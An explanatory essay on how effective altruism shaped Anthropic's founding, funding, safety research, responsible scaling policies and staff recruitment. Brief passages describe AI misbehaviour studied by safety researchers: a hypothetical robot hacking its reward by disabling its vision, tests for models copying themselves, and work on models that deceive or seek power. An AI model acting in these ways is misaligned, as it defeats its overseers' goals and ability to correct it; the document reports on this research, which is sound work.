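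Daniela Amodei had worked in non-profits and international development before she joined the payments company Stripe, and had expected to return to that work. When Greg Brockman, her former boss at Stripe, was starting OpenAI, she told him that her brother Dario was the smartest person she knew and that Brockman would be lucky to hire him. She had links to EA, but she recommended Dario as his sister and Brockman's former employee.

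### Leaving OpenAI

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei became vice-president of research and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. The founders recall that the research on scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data, began inside the safety team he had started. The people at OpenAI who worried most about powerful AI were therefore also building the company's most powerful systems. They said they pursued scaling because they thought forecasts of AI progress would make people take them, and safety, seriously, and because they wanted to train models on human judgements of their answers, which existing models were not capable enough for.

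Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 and planned the company in masked meetings in one another's back gardens. According to the forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, the Amodeis said in 2022 that they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small, tightly aligned team. Dario Amodei added that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art, because studying their safety requires having them, but should not race ahead of other labs.

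This account came from people who had just left, and it is polite. The Information, a technology news site, gave a less polite one in a profile of Amodei, which appeared in Chinese as ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). According to the profile, Amodei had long feared that Sam Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. While OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share research openly, he pushed for reviews of whether publishing it would be dangerous, and made much of his team's code private. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach human-level intelligence, which delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months.

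In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei rejected two common explanations for the group's departure, the Microsoft deal and OpenAI's turn towards commercial work. He said that he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself and that the disagreement was about how to do it. He also thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision rather than leave with trusted colleagues and pursue his own. The central issue in both the interview and the profile is trust in the people running OpenAI, though only the profile names Altman.

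Effective altruism probably shaped Amodei's objections in the split from OpenAI. Fear that a rival will control the most powerful AI is hardly unique to the movement, and Elon Musk helped start OpenAI because he had the same fear about Google. Amodei's early worry about publishing dangerous research is closer to EA thinking, since Open Philanthropy had made the same point about OpenAI's openness. The years he and his colleagues had spent working together on GPT-2, scaling and GPT-3 more easily explain why so many of them followed him.

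The departure also undid much of what Open Philanthropy had hoped to gain from its 2017 grant. It had counted on its informal ties to OpenAI's staff, but Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Christiano had all left by early 2021, and Karnofsky left the board the same year.

### The first two rounds

In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first large investment, a $124 million Series A round led by Jaan Tallinn. Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a hostile Chinese history of the company's origins, also records that Tallinn led the round. He had deliberately kept his earlier investment in DeepMind small. The other investors Anthropic named were Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic; the investor James McClave; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Moskovitz and the Swiss non-profit had clear ties to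 effective altruism through their giving, while McClave and Schmidt have no known ties to it.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B in April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who called himself an effective altruist, led the round, and about $500 million came from his companies. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Swiss non-profit.

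Anthropic did not publish what each investor paid, but the known figures are enough for a fairly narrow range.

| Raised by the end of 2022 | Amount | From investors with EA ties |
|---|---|---|
| Series B, Bankman-Fried's companies | ~$500m | all |
| Series B, everyone else | ~$80m | unknown, probably most |
| Series A | $124m | unknown, probably more than half |
| Total | $704m | at least 71% |

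Investors with EA ties supplied at least 71% of Anthropic's $704 million in early funding, counting only the $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies. If half of the remaining $204 million came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the others with EA ties, the share would be about 86%. It must be below 100%, because McClave and Schmidt, who aren't counted in this group, also invested.

Anthropic could very likely have raised smaller sums elsewhere, since its founders had built GPT-3 and ordinary investors were already backing AI start-ups. Cohere, a Canadian language-model company, raised $125 million in February 2022, and Inflection, co-founded by DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, raised $225 million that spring. It is much less likely that anyone else would have invested $500 million in a research company with no product, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic finished training the first version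 of Claude that summer.

Money was no longer scarce for Anthropic after ChatGPT's release. Google invested about $300 million in early 2023, and the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round that May. EA-linked money was therefore hard to replace only from the spring of 2021 to the start of 2023. Without it, Anthropic would probably still have existed, but with fewer chips and a later or weaker first model.

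### What Bankman-Fried's money bought

Bankman-Fried was the largest investor, but his shares carried no voting rights and he got no seat on the board. His companies invested almost 17 times as much in Anthropic as Open Philanthropy had granted to OpenAI, but got less formal say in return. The movement had some presence on Anthropic's early board, since Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on it until 2024.

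It is also debatable whether this was EA money. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking his customers' deposits. Prosecutors said he had used those deposits to buy the Anthropic shares, among other things. If so, an effective altruist made the investment with his customers' money.

The shares passed to the FTX bankruptcy estate, which held just under 8% of Anthropic by early 2024. In March the estate agreed to sell about two thirds of them for $884 million. The largest buyer, at $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. In June the estate sold the rest for about $452 million to a group of buyers led by the investment firm G Squared. It received $1.34 billion in total, about 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid, and used the proceeds to help repay FTX's customers and other creditors.

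At that price, the whole company was worth about $17 billion. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it was valued at around $1.5 trillion. New shares would have diluted the stake by then, but even if it had shrunk to a quarter of its size, roughly 2% of the company, it would have been worth about $30 billion. The sale transferred the largest block of Anthropic shares ever bought by an effective altruist to investors with no particular connection to the movement.

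### Later money

Amazon invested $4 billion by March 2024 and committed another $4 billion that November, for a total of more than eleven times what Anthropic had raised by the end of 2022. Google's total passed $3 billion in early 2025. Adding only these two companies' money to the first two rounds reduces the EA-linked share from at least 71% to between 4% and 6%, and counting every other investor would reduce it further.

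In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest a combined total of up to $15 billion in Anthropic. A year later, Anthropic offered the public 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion, and raised a further $26 billion privately from Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and four other technology companies.

Early investors' stakes in Anthropic shrank more slowly than their share of the total cash invested, because they bought when the company was cheap. FTX's $500 million investment still amounted to nearly 8% of the company in 2024, while Amazon was investing eight times as much cash. But investors have never bought a majority of the votes at Anthropic. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on most matters even after the public offering, so the Amodeis' long acquaintance with effective altruism probably influenced how the company was run more than Bankman-Fried's $500 million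 did.

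## Why effective altruists ranked AI risk first, and what safety teams took from them

When Dario Amodei chose between two health charities for his 2009 donation, he first compared how many deaths each prevented per dollar. Effective altruists compare whole problems, such as malaria and AI, in the same way before they look at particular charities. In 2016 the movement's largest funder decided to put more senior staff time into AI than into any other cause that year. People who shared its reasoning then wrote a research agenda, a set of tests and a kind of company policy, and frontier labs adopted all of them to some degree.

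### Comparing whole problems

Cause prioritisation asks how much good one more dollar would do if it went to a given problem. Effective altruists often write the answer as a product:

good per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness.

Scale is the good done by solving another 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. A gift of $1 million adds 10% to the resources of a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.01% to those of a field that spends $10 billion. If the two problems are equal in scale and tractability, the gift does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field.

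The case for prioritizing AI risk is weakest on tractability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, from 5% to 4.99%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation (0.0001 × 8 billion), at $1,250 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for mosquito nets. In this example, AI safety looks roughly three to four times as cost-effective.

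If the same $1 billion lowered the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, the cost per life would rise to $12,500, and even the nets would save more than twice as many lives per dollar as AI safety.

| Use of $1 billion | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, if it cuts extinction risk by 0.01 points (invented) | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| AI safety, if it cuts extinction risk by 0.001 points (invented) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
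| GiveWell's top charities, if they could absorb it at 2022–2024 costs | ~180,000–290,000 | $3,500–5,500 |

The ranking reverses somewhere between 0.0023 and 0.0036 points. Nobody can observe whether a grant's effect is above or below that threshold, because history happens only once and a change this small can't be detected in it. GiveWell's estimates are uncertain too, but they draw on many good studies of bed nets and medicines.

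Longtermists would reply that the example leaves out most of the people at stake. If human survival would lead to another 80 billion lives, each figure for lives saved by AI safety grows elevenfold, and the pessimistic guess becomes about $1,140 per life. With enough future people, AI safety is the better use of money on almost any guess above zero. But a grant could also do harm by making dangerous AI arrive sooner, and counting future people would make that harm eleven times larger as well.

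### Open Philanthropy's case for AI

Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) made Open Philanthropy's case for prioritizing AI risk on the grounds of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. But he was reasoning by expected value, and he could think of no other development as likely to transform the world in that time whose best and worst outcomes were so far apart.

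He worried most that somebody might misuse a very powerful system, or that a system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers couldn't foresee or stop. He ranked job losses and inequality lower because they would probably develop gradually, were unlikely to amount to a global catastrophe and already had more people working on them. Seven years later, Anthropic's safety policy reflected the same priorities.

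On neglectedness, Karnofsky found only a few organisations devoted to these risks, most of them connected to effective altruism (EA), and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. The one comparable private donor he knew of, Elon Musk, had shifted his focus to OpenAI.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because work on a technology decades away could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he had come to think the technology might be closer, which made research on existing methods more likely to still apply. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that some technical problems were already worth working on. He also thought that even failed projects would increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the risks. This last argument makes the case harder to refute, because a funder can count new researchers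 much more easily than it can measure a reduction in risk.

Karnofsky listed his own doubts at length. He worried that the effective altruism community and his closest technical advisers formed an echo chamber. As a check, his team asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it didn't know well and got 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but some prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, which weakened the check.

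Open Philanthropy later examined the case for AI risk in more depth. Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that when he joined in early 2019, the organisation was starting to build a team to investigate the beliefs behind its priorities. The team summed up the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" and wrote long public reports on each. They modelled the reports on GiveWell's write-ups on bed nets, hoping that a reader who didn't trust the staff could still find the mistakes. The reports made the reasoning far easier to criticise, but Open Philanthropy began this work more than two years after it had committed its senior staff's time to AI risk.

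### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, the month after Karnofsky's post, six researchers published a list of technical problems that filled much of the gap in his argument. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They illustrated five ways it could happen with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

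- The robot knocks over a vase because its goal mentions only cleaning (negative side effects).
- It covers a mess instead of cleaning it, or switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws out somebody's phone because its owners can't check every decision (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It applies habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

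"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately presents problems that sound minor. Public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, and the paper argues that researchers could study accidents productively without such scenarios, which tended to invite imprecise speculation. It discusses Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's institutes under the label "Futurist Community" and describes the work of Yudkowsky's institute as more philosophical than its own.

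*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nevertheless had close links to the funder that had just made AI a priority. In a short post with the same title, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the paper's six authors as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to judge whether the risks were tractable, and added a link to it in his May post. So some of the advice that had changed his mind probably came from the same few people as the paper he then cited in support. This overlap is the echo chamber he had worried about, though it doesn't make the paper's five problems any less real.

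The effective altruism movement contributed little of the money behind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Google paid for most of the work, since it employed three of the authors, and OpenAI employed a fourth. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, had a grant from a Future of Life Institute programme. Musk provided most of the programme's funding, and Open Philanthropy also contributed.

OpenAI and DeepMind soon worked on the listed problems. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, DeepMind's Shane Legg and others published a way to train a system on people's choices between pairs of its actions. This method addresses scalable oversight because people need to judge only a small fraction of what the system does. The same year, DeepMind researchers released a set of small test worlds for several of the other problems. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with a method derived from the human-feedback work, so research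 that began partly for safety also helped make language models commercially successful.

The labs might have done this work without *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, acknowledged that machine learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the five problems. Some of the later work also came from people who had written the paper and would probably have pursued it anyway. The list seems to have mattered mostly because it let ordinary machine learning researchers work on safety without first accepting Bostrom's arguments.

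### Testing for dangerous capabilities

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Beth Barnes led its ARC Evals team, which tested what the newest models could do. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Barnes said she wanted somebody to check whether potentially dangerous systems were safe before companies built them, and certainly before companies gave them internet access.

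Her team looked in particular for autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire money or computers, copy itself and deal with obstacles. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4, and ARC found in preliminary experiments that the versions it tried were ineffective at this. OpenAI published the finding when it released the model in March 2023. Outside testing thus became part of a major release, but the result gave OpenAI no reason to delay, so nobody learned how the company would have responded to a worse one.

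EA-linked money helped fund ARC early on. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 in general support, and then $1.25 million over two years from November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. ARC also did theoretical research, so only part of this money can have reached Barnes's team. The Future of Life Institute funded the testing team more directly. Its *Alignment Research Center* (2023) records a recommended $1.4 million, partly to create measurements that labs "can make commitments around". The institute published this in July 2023, two months before any lab made such a commitment.

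Open Philanthropy's two grants to ARC total about a twentieth of what it gave OpenAI in 2017, but their results are easier to trace because ARC Evals published a proposal that companies adopted.

The team became an independent organisation called METR in December 2023. METR says its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a scheme run from the conference organisation TED and backed by the Gates Foundation, among others (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Its other supporters include EA-linked donors such as Longview Philanthropy, and bodies outside the movement such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes extensive use of free access to their models.

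### The responsible scaling policy

A test is little use unless a company has decided beforehand how to respond to the result. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers publish that decision. In an RSP, a company states which capabilities it can handle with its current safeguards and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model. If it couldn't secure the model well enough, it would have to hold off on developing more capable ones.

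METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and METR's Chris Painter for help with the framing and language. Christiano and Karnofsky had both worked with Open Philanthropy, so people with EA ties had a large part in inventing this kind of policy. They pitched it to people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. Development would continue until tests found dangerous capabilities and then halt, so both people who expected catastrophe and people who thought such fears premature could support it.

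Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before the proposal appeared. Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Claude was then at ASL-2. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of autonomy, would need the much stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

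Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered misuse by people and destructive autonomous action by models, which are close to the two dangers Karnofsky had ranked highest in 2016. It did not cover unemployment, an example he had ranked lower. It described Anthropic's work on bias, misinformation and toxicity as complementary and left that work to other programmes.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. To meet the standard, it built classifiers, which are separate programs that check what users type and what Claude answers and block material that could help to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that he believes Anthropic would not have made Claude as hard to trick on these subjects without something very like the RSP. The classifiers slowed or annoyed some customers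 and required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. A published goal gave staff a reason to insist on them.

Karnofsky's doubts about the policy are more telling because he helped devise it. He is unsure whether the classifiers were worth all the effort. He also thinks the policy may have pushed Anthropic to focus on stopping the theft of its models and give less attention to duller, broader security improvements.

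The later levels caused more serious problems. Karnofsky expected them to require protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and saw no way to achieve that without halting or drastically slowing development. Declaring that a model had reached one of these levels could therefore do the company great damage. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

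In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, removing the implication that it would pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risks were low, but they couldn't show that they were high either, and even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place by itself.

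The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, sometimes with outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this structure.

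Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, so it broke no formal promise when it gave up the commitment to pause or delay. But it had singled out that commitment when it asked other developers to follow, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs, and the 2023 proposal did include an escape clause for a company whose rivals were racing ahead. The proposal also included the question of whether a developer was prepared to pause, however, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave. An April update added that Anthropic remains free to pause if it sees fit.

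### Did companies with fewer EA ties do the same?

In December 2023 OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own example for both. It has an interest in making that claim, but the timing is consistent with it, and both labs employed people who knew the framework's inventors. Meta is a better test of the claim because it had no comparable ties to effective altruism.

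Meta published its first framework in February 2025, and Musk's company xAI published a draft of its own the same month. Both were among sixteen companies that had promised the British and South Korean governments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish such frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The timing suggests that this public promise explains Meta's behaviour better than any belief its managers might have held about existential risk.

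The British government was already advocating "responsible capability scaling" in autumn 2023, and by the time the companies made their promise in Seoul, Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies that the others could copy. The governments spread an idea that people with EA ties had largely designed. Some governments, including those of California and the European Union, have since written such frameworks into law.

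Meta's document also differed in content. It set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for models that escape human control. Meta thus adopted the form of the policy without the concern that most distinguishes Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's followers from other people who worry about technology. xAI did include loss of control, but it is a poor comparison because Musk has feared losing control of AI since his lunch with Demis Hassabis in 2012, and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, runs a non-profit that Open Philanthropy has funded.

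If ARC Evals had never existed, companies would probably still have published something about severe risks by 2025, because governments were asking them to and other dangerous industries have long had graded safety levels. They would have been less likely to agree on capability thresholds tied to a promise to stop. It is unclear whether that promise changes what companies do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he doesn't expect any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

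### Did the agenda crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. In *Wired* in November 2022, she argued that effective altruists were pushing a dangerous kind of AI safety, which directed money and talent towards a hypothetical apocalypse and the companies building the technology. The following March, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Gebru and three of her co-authors replied that the letter ignored harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. In January 2023, *Time* had reported that an outsourcing firm paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

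Effective altruists did rank such harms lower, and Karnofsky openly explained why. Safety researchers usually reply that the two kinds of work help each other. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported research on fairness and privacy and expected it to overlap with their own. But support is easy to state, so the objection has to be tested by looking at how attention, money and jobs are distributed.

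There is good evidence that warnings about existential risk don't draw public attention away from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which concerned participants much more to begin with. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't rule out slower effects on editors or politicians.

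Policy also continued to address present harms. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, observe that government documents on AI very commonly include large sections on ethics, which they call an unusual success for a new technology. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that researchers at the White House symposia on AI in summer 2016 often insisted that the talks should deal only with short-term issues.

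The effect of the money is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's AI grants probably did not displace research on bias or labour, because by the funder's own criteria the money would more likely have gone to malaria, farm animals or pandemics. But the grants created jobs and prestige in AI safety and not in research on present harms, and a student choosing a thesis topic in 2018 could see which was growing. No study seems to have measured how many people this drew away from work on present harms.

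Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023. Neither company was known for ties to effective altruism, and both were laying off thousands of people at the time, so cost-cutting is a simpler explanation than the movement's influence. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google came almost three years before the first responsible scaling policy (RSP).

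The best evidence that the agenda displaced other work inside a lab comes from Karnofsky, one of its designers, who worried that people who care about safety would spend their time complying with the RSP instead of on what should be their top priorities. He meant other safety and security work, and he gives no example involving bias or labour conditions. Still, if the policy could crowd out ordinary security work at a company as concerned with safety as Anthropic, it could presumably crowd out fairness research too.

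Part of Gebru's criticism would hold even if nothing had been displaced. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against a defined use. They wanted companies to build systems with a limited purpose instead. ARC Evals had tried to avoid the problem by testing for one specific danger at a time. Anthropic's experience with biology partly supports the critics. After more than two years of such tests, including a wet-lab trial, Anthropic could not say with confidence whether its models' biological risks were low or high.

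## How people move from effective altruism into safety and policy teams

In 2016, Karnofsky hoped that grants for work on AI risk would bring more technically skilled people into the field. Effective altruists and their funders have since paid for student groups, career advice, training programmes and research grants that can lead such people, step by step, into a lab or a government office. Few people take every step, and some of the best-known recruits took none.

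### Student groups and first courses

Many people first encounter the movement's ideas at university. Student groups hold talks and run courses in which newcomers read about and discuss topics such as cause prioritisation. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports many of these groups, and Open Philanthropy has paid some of their organisers. Several universities now also have separate AI safety groups, so a student can start with AI without hearing the case for other causes, such as malaria prevention. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, runs courses on AI safety and pandemic prevention for people who want to move into those fields.

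It is hard to tell how many lab employees started this way. CEA's participation figures cover all its programmes and causes, and students who sign up for a course on AI risk were probably already interested in the subject.

80,000 Hours, the careers charity, gave away about 45,000 books in 2023 and 32,000 in 2024, and advertised widely on social media. It then cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million because advertisements and sponsored videos had attracted fewer of its most promising users than it had hoped (80,000 Hours, 2025).

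### Advice and the job board

80,000 Hours has ranked catastrophic risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It is free to use, and its largest funder is Coefficient Giving. Its advisers discuss people's options and make introductions, and its job board lists vacancies that its staff consider useful for the world or good preparation for later work. Both services grew quickly.

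| 80,000 Hours | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls held | 284 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies published | 1,820 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 961,519 |

In 2020 the charity held roughly one call for every three applications, and by 2024 it held one for every seven. It therefore increasingly advises people who already looked promising, which makes it harder to attribute their later success to the advice.

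The charity 80,000 Hours includes Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, in its list of people who changed their plans. Both have since mentored newcomers to the field. But the charity chose which stories to publish, so people who regretted taking its advice are unlikely to appear.

By September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a position through its job board during 2024. It thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times what it counts, since people report late or not at all. The 2024 count includes volunteer projects and grants, and covers every cause on the board.

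A survey of 91 employers, described in 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, provides a partial check. It found about 181 placements that 80,000 Hours hadn't known about. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come from the job board. That is a substantial share, but employers who value the board may have been more likely to answer, and some of those candidates would have found the vacancy anyway.

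The headhunters at 80,000 Hours have better evidence that they made a difference. They send employers lists of candidates, and the charity counts 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone who had not applied and whom it was not otherwise considering. It seems safer to conclude that someone else would have got the job, or that it would have been filled later, than to infer, as the charity does, that it would probably have stayed empty. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged in a 2026 recruitment notice that roughly half the people hired for roles on which it ran searches had never been in its database.

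### MATS and other fellowships

The best-documented training programme is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Its fellows do research for about three months under experienced mentors, some of whom work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to MATS, each fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing, meals and travel.

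About 2,200 people applied for that summer's programme. MATS used a language model to screen out weak applications and score the rest, let about 600 people apply to particular mentors, and made about 120 offers. At $27,000 per person, stipends and computing alone cost about $3.2 million for 120 people. In 2024 MATS thanked funders including Open Philanthropy, donors on Manifund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn largely finances.

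The programme also gives labs a long job trial that somebody else pays for. Mentors observe fellows' work for weeks and can then recommend or hire them. MATS reported that, after the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference.

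MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, and said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. About 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

The 80% is difficult to interpret because MATS can't follow everybody. Its most detailed published survey, from 2024, reached 72 alumni of the first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of these, 78% (about 56 people) were doing alignment research or related work. The true share for all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the roughly 85 people who didn't reply were doing such work. It is probably nearer the top of that range, although successful alumni have more reason to answer.

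In the same survey, only 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment, while another 29% were doing independent research on it. Independent researchers often live on grants from bodies such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists set up to fund individuals as well as organisations. One of the alumni had applied for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

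Even a complete survey would not show how much difference MATS made, because some fellows would have found work in AI safety without it. For example, if 80% of fellows found such work and 60% (an invented number) would have done so anyway, the programme added 20 percentage points. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, so many of its fellows would surely have done well elsewhere.

The approximately 480 people who reached the last stage of MATS selection in 2026 without receiving an offer are a useful comparison group. If MATS tracked them as carefully as its fellows, the difference in outcomes between the two groups would give a rough upper estimate of the program's effect, because mentors presumably chose the stronger candidates. For now, the evidence is mostly testimony. About 30% of the alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have come without a stipend, so the money wasn't decisive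 for them, although the mentor may have been. At the other extreme, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships through their LinkedIn profiles. They included 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI (a research centre on AI governance) and 62 from the Talos Network, which prepares people for policy careers in Europe. About 80% were still in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. But Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition, and people whose plans fell through may be less likely to list a fellowship on their profile.

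Only 12% of Clay's sample had done another fellowship first, and 11% did one afterwards. The first figure is probably too low, because people seldom list junior programmes on LinkedIn. Still, the fellowships seem to recruit mainly people who haven't been through similar programmes. A typical fellow may well be a doctoral student or software engineer who applied directly, rather than someone the movement has guided since their first year at university.

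Some fellows end up building models instead of working on their safety. Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. MATS learned of two alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest part of a model's training. Whether this is a failure depends on whether one thinks it helps to have people worried about AI in such jobs.

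### From a grantmaker to a lab

The two most prominent moves of 2025 did not go through any of these programmes. Holden Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to work on AI safety. That July he moved from co-chief executive to director of AI strategy there, and in 2024 he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of technical staff, to work on its responsible scaling policy and other safety plans.

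Karnofsky was an obvious choice because he had helped frame the idea of such policies and had family ties to the company's leaders. His appointment is therefore very weak evidence of how an effective altruist without those connections would fare.

Joe Carlsmith studied philosophy as a graduate student. One of his first projects at Open Philanthropy, while he was still on trial there, was to estimate what its funding of cage-free egg campaigns had achieved. He later led the team that examined the organisation's beliefs about AI, and wrote about whether AI systems might seek power or deceive their makers. He left at the end of October 2025 for a job at Anthropic, due to start in mid-November, helping to design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it.

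Open Philanthropy paid a philosopher for almost seven years to study the motives of future AI systems, which few other employers would have done. Anthropic then hired him to help decide how an existing AI system should behave. He might have written about AI at a university instead, but he values the freedom from academic constraints that Open Philanthropy gave him. The movement's money plausibly helped him become a candidate for the Anthropic job, as well as helping him move into it.

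Some people earlier in their careers have gone from the programmes into jobs at labs. One MATS alumnus paused a doctorate in 2024 to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. The team works on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study how it happens. Hubinger came to Anthropic from Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also hired from effective altruism circles, for policy as well as research. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which grew out of the effective altruism movement in German-speaking Europe, before he joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022. He left in 2024. Allan Dafoe founded GovAI inside Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and later moved to Google DeepMind to work on governance. GovAI has received funding from Open Philanthropy. On that evidence alone, Dafoe counts as EA-linked but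 not EA-affiliated.

### Posts in government

People also move into government, sometimes after working at a lab. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Early-career applicants more often enter through a fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for instance, places people with technical knowledge in American government offices, and Open Philanthropy has been one of its main funders.

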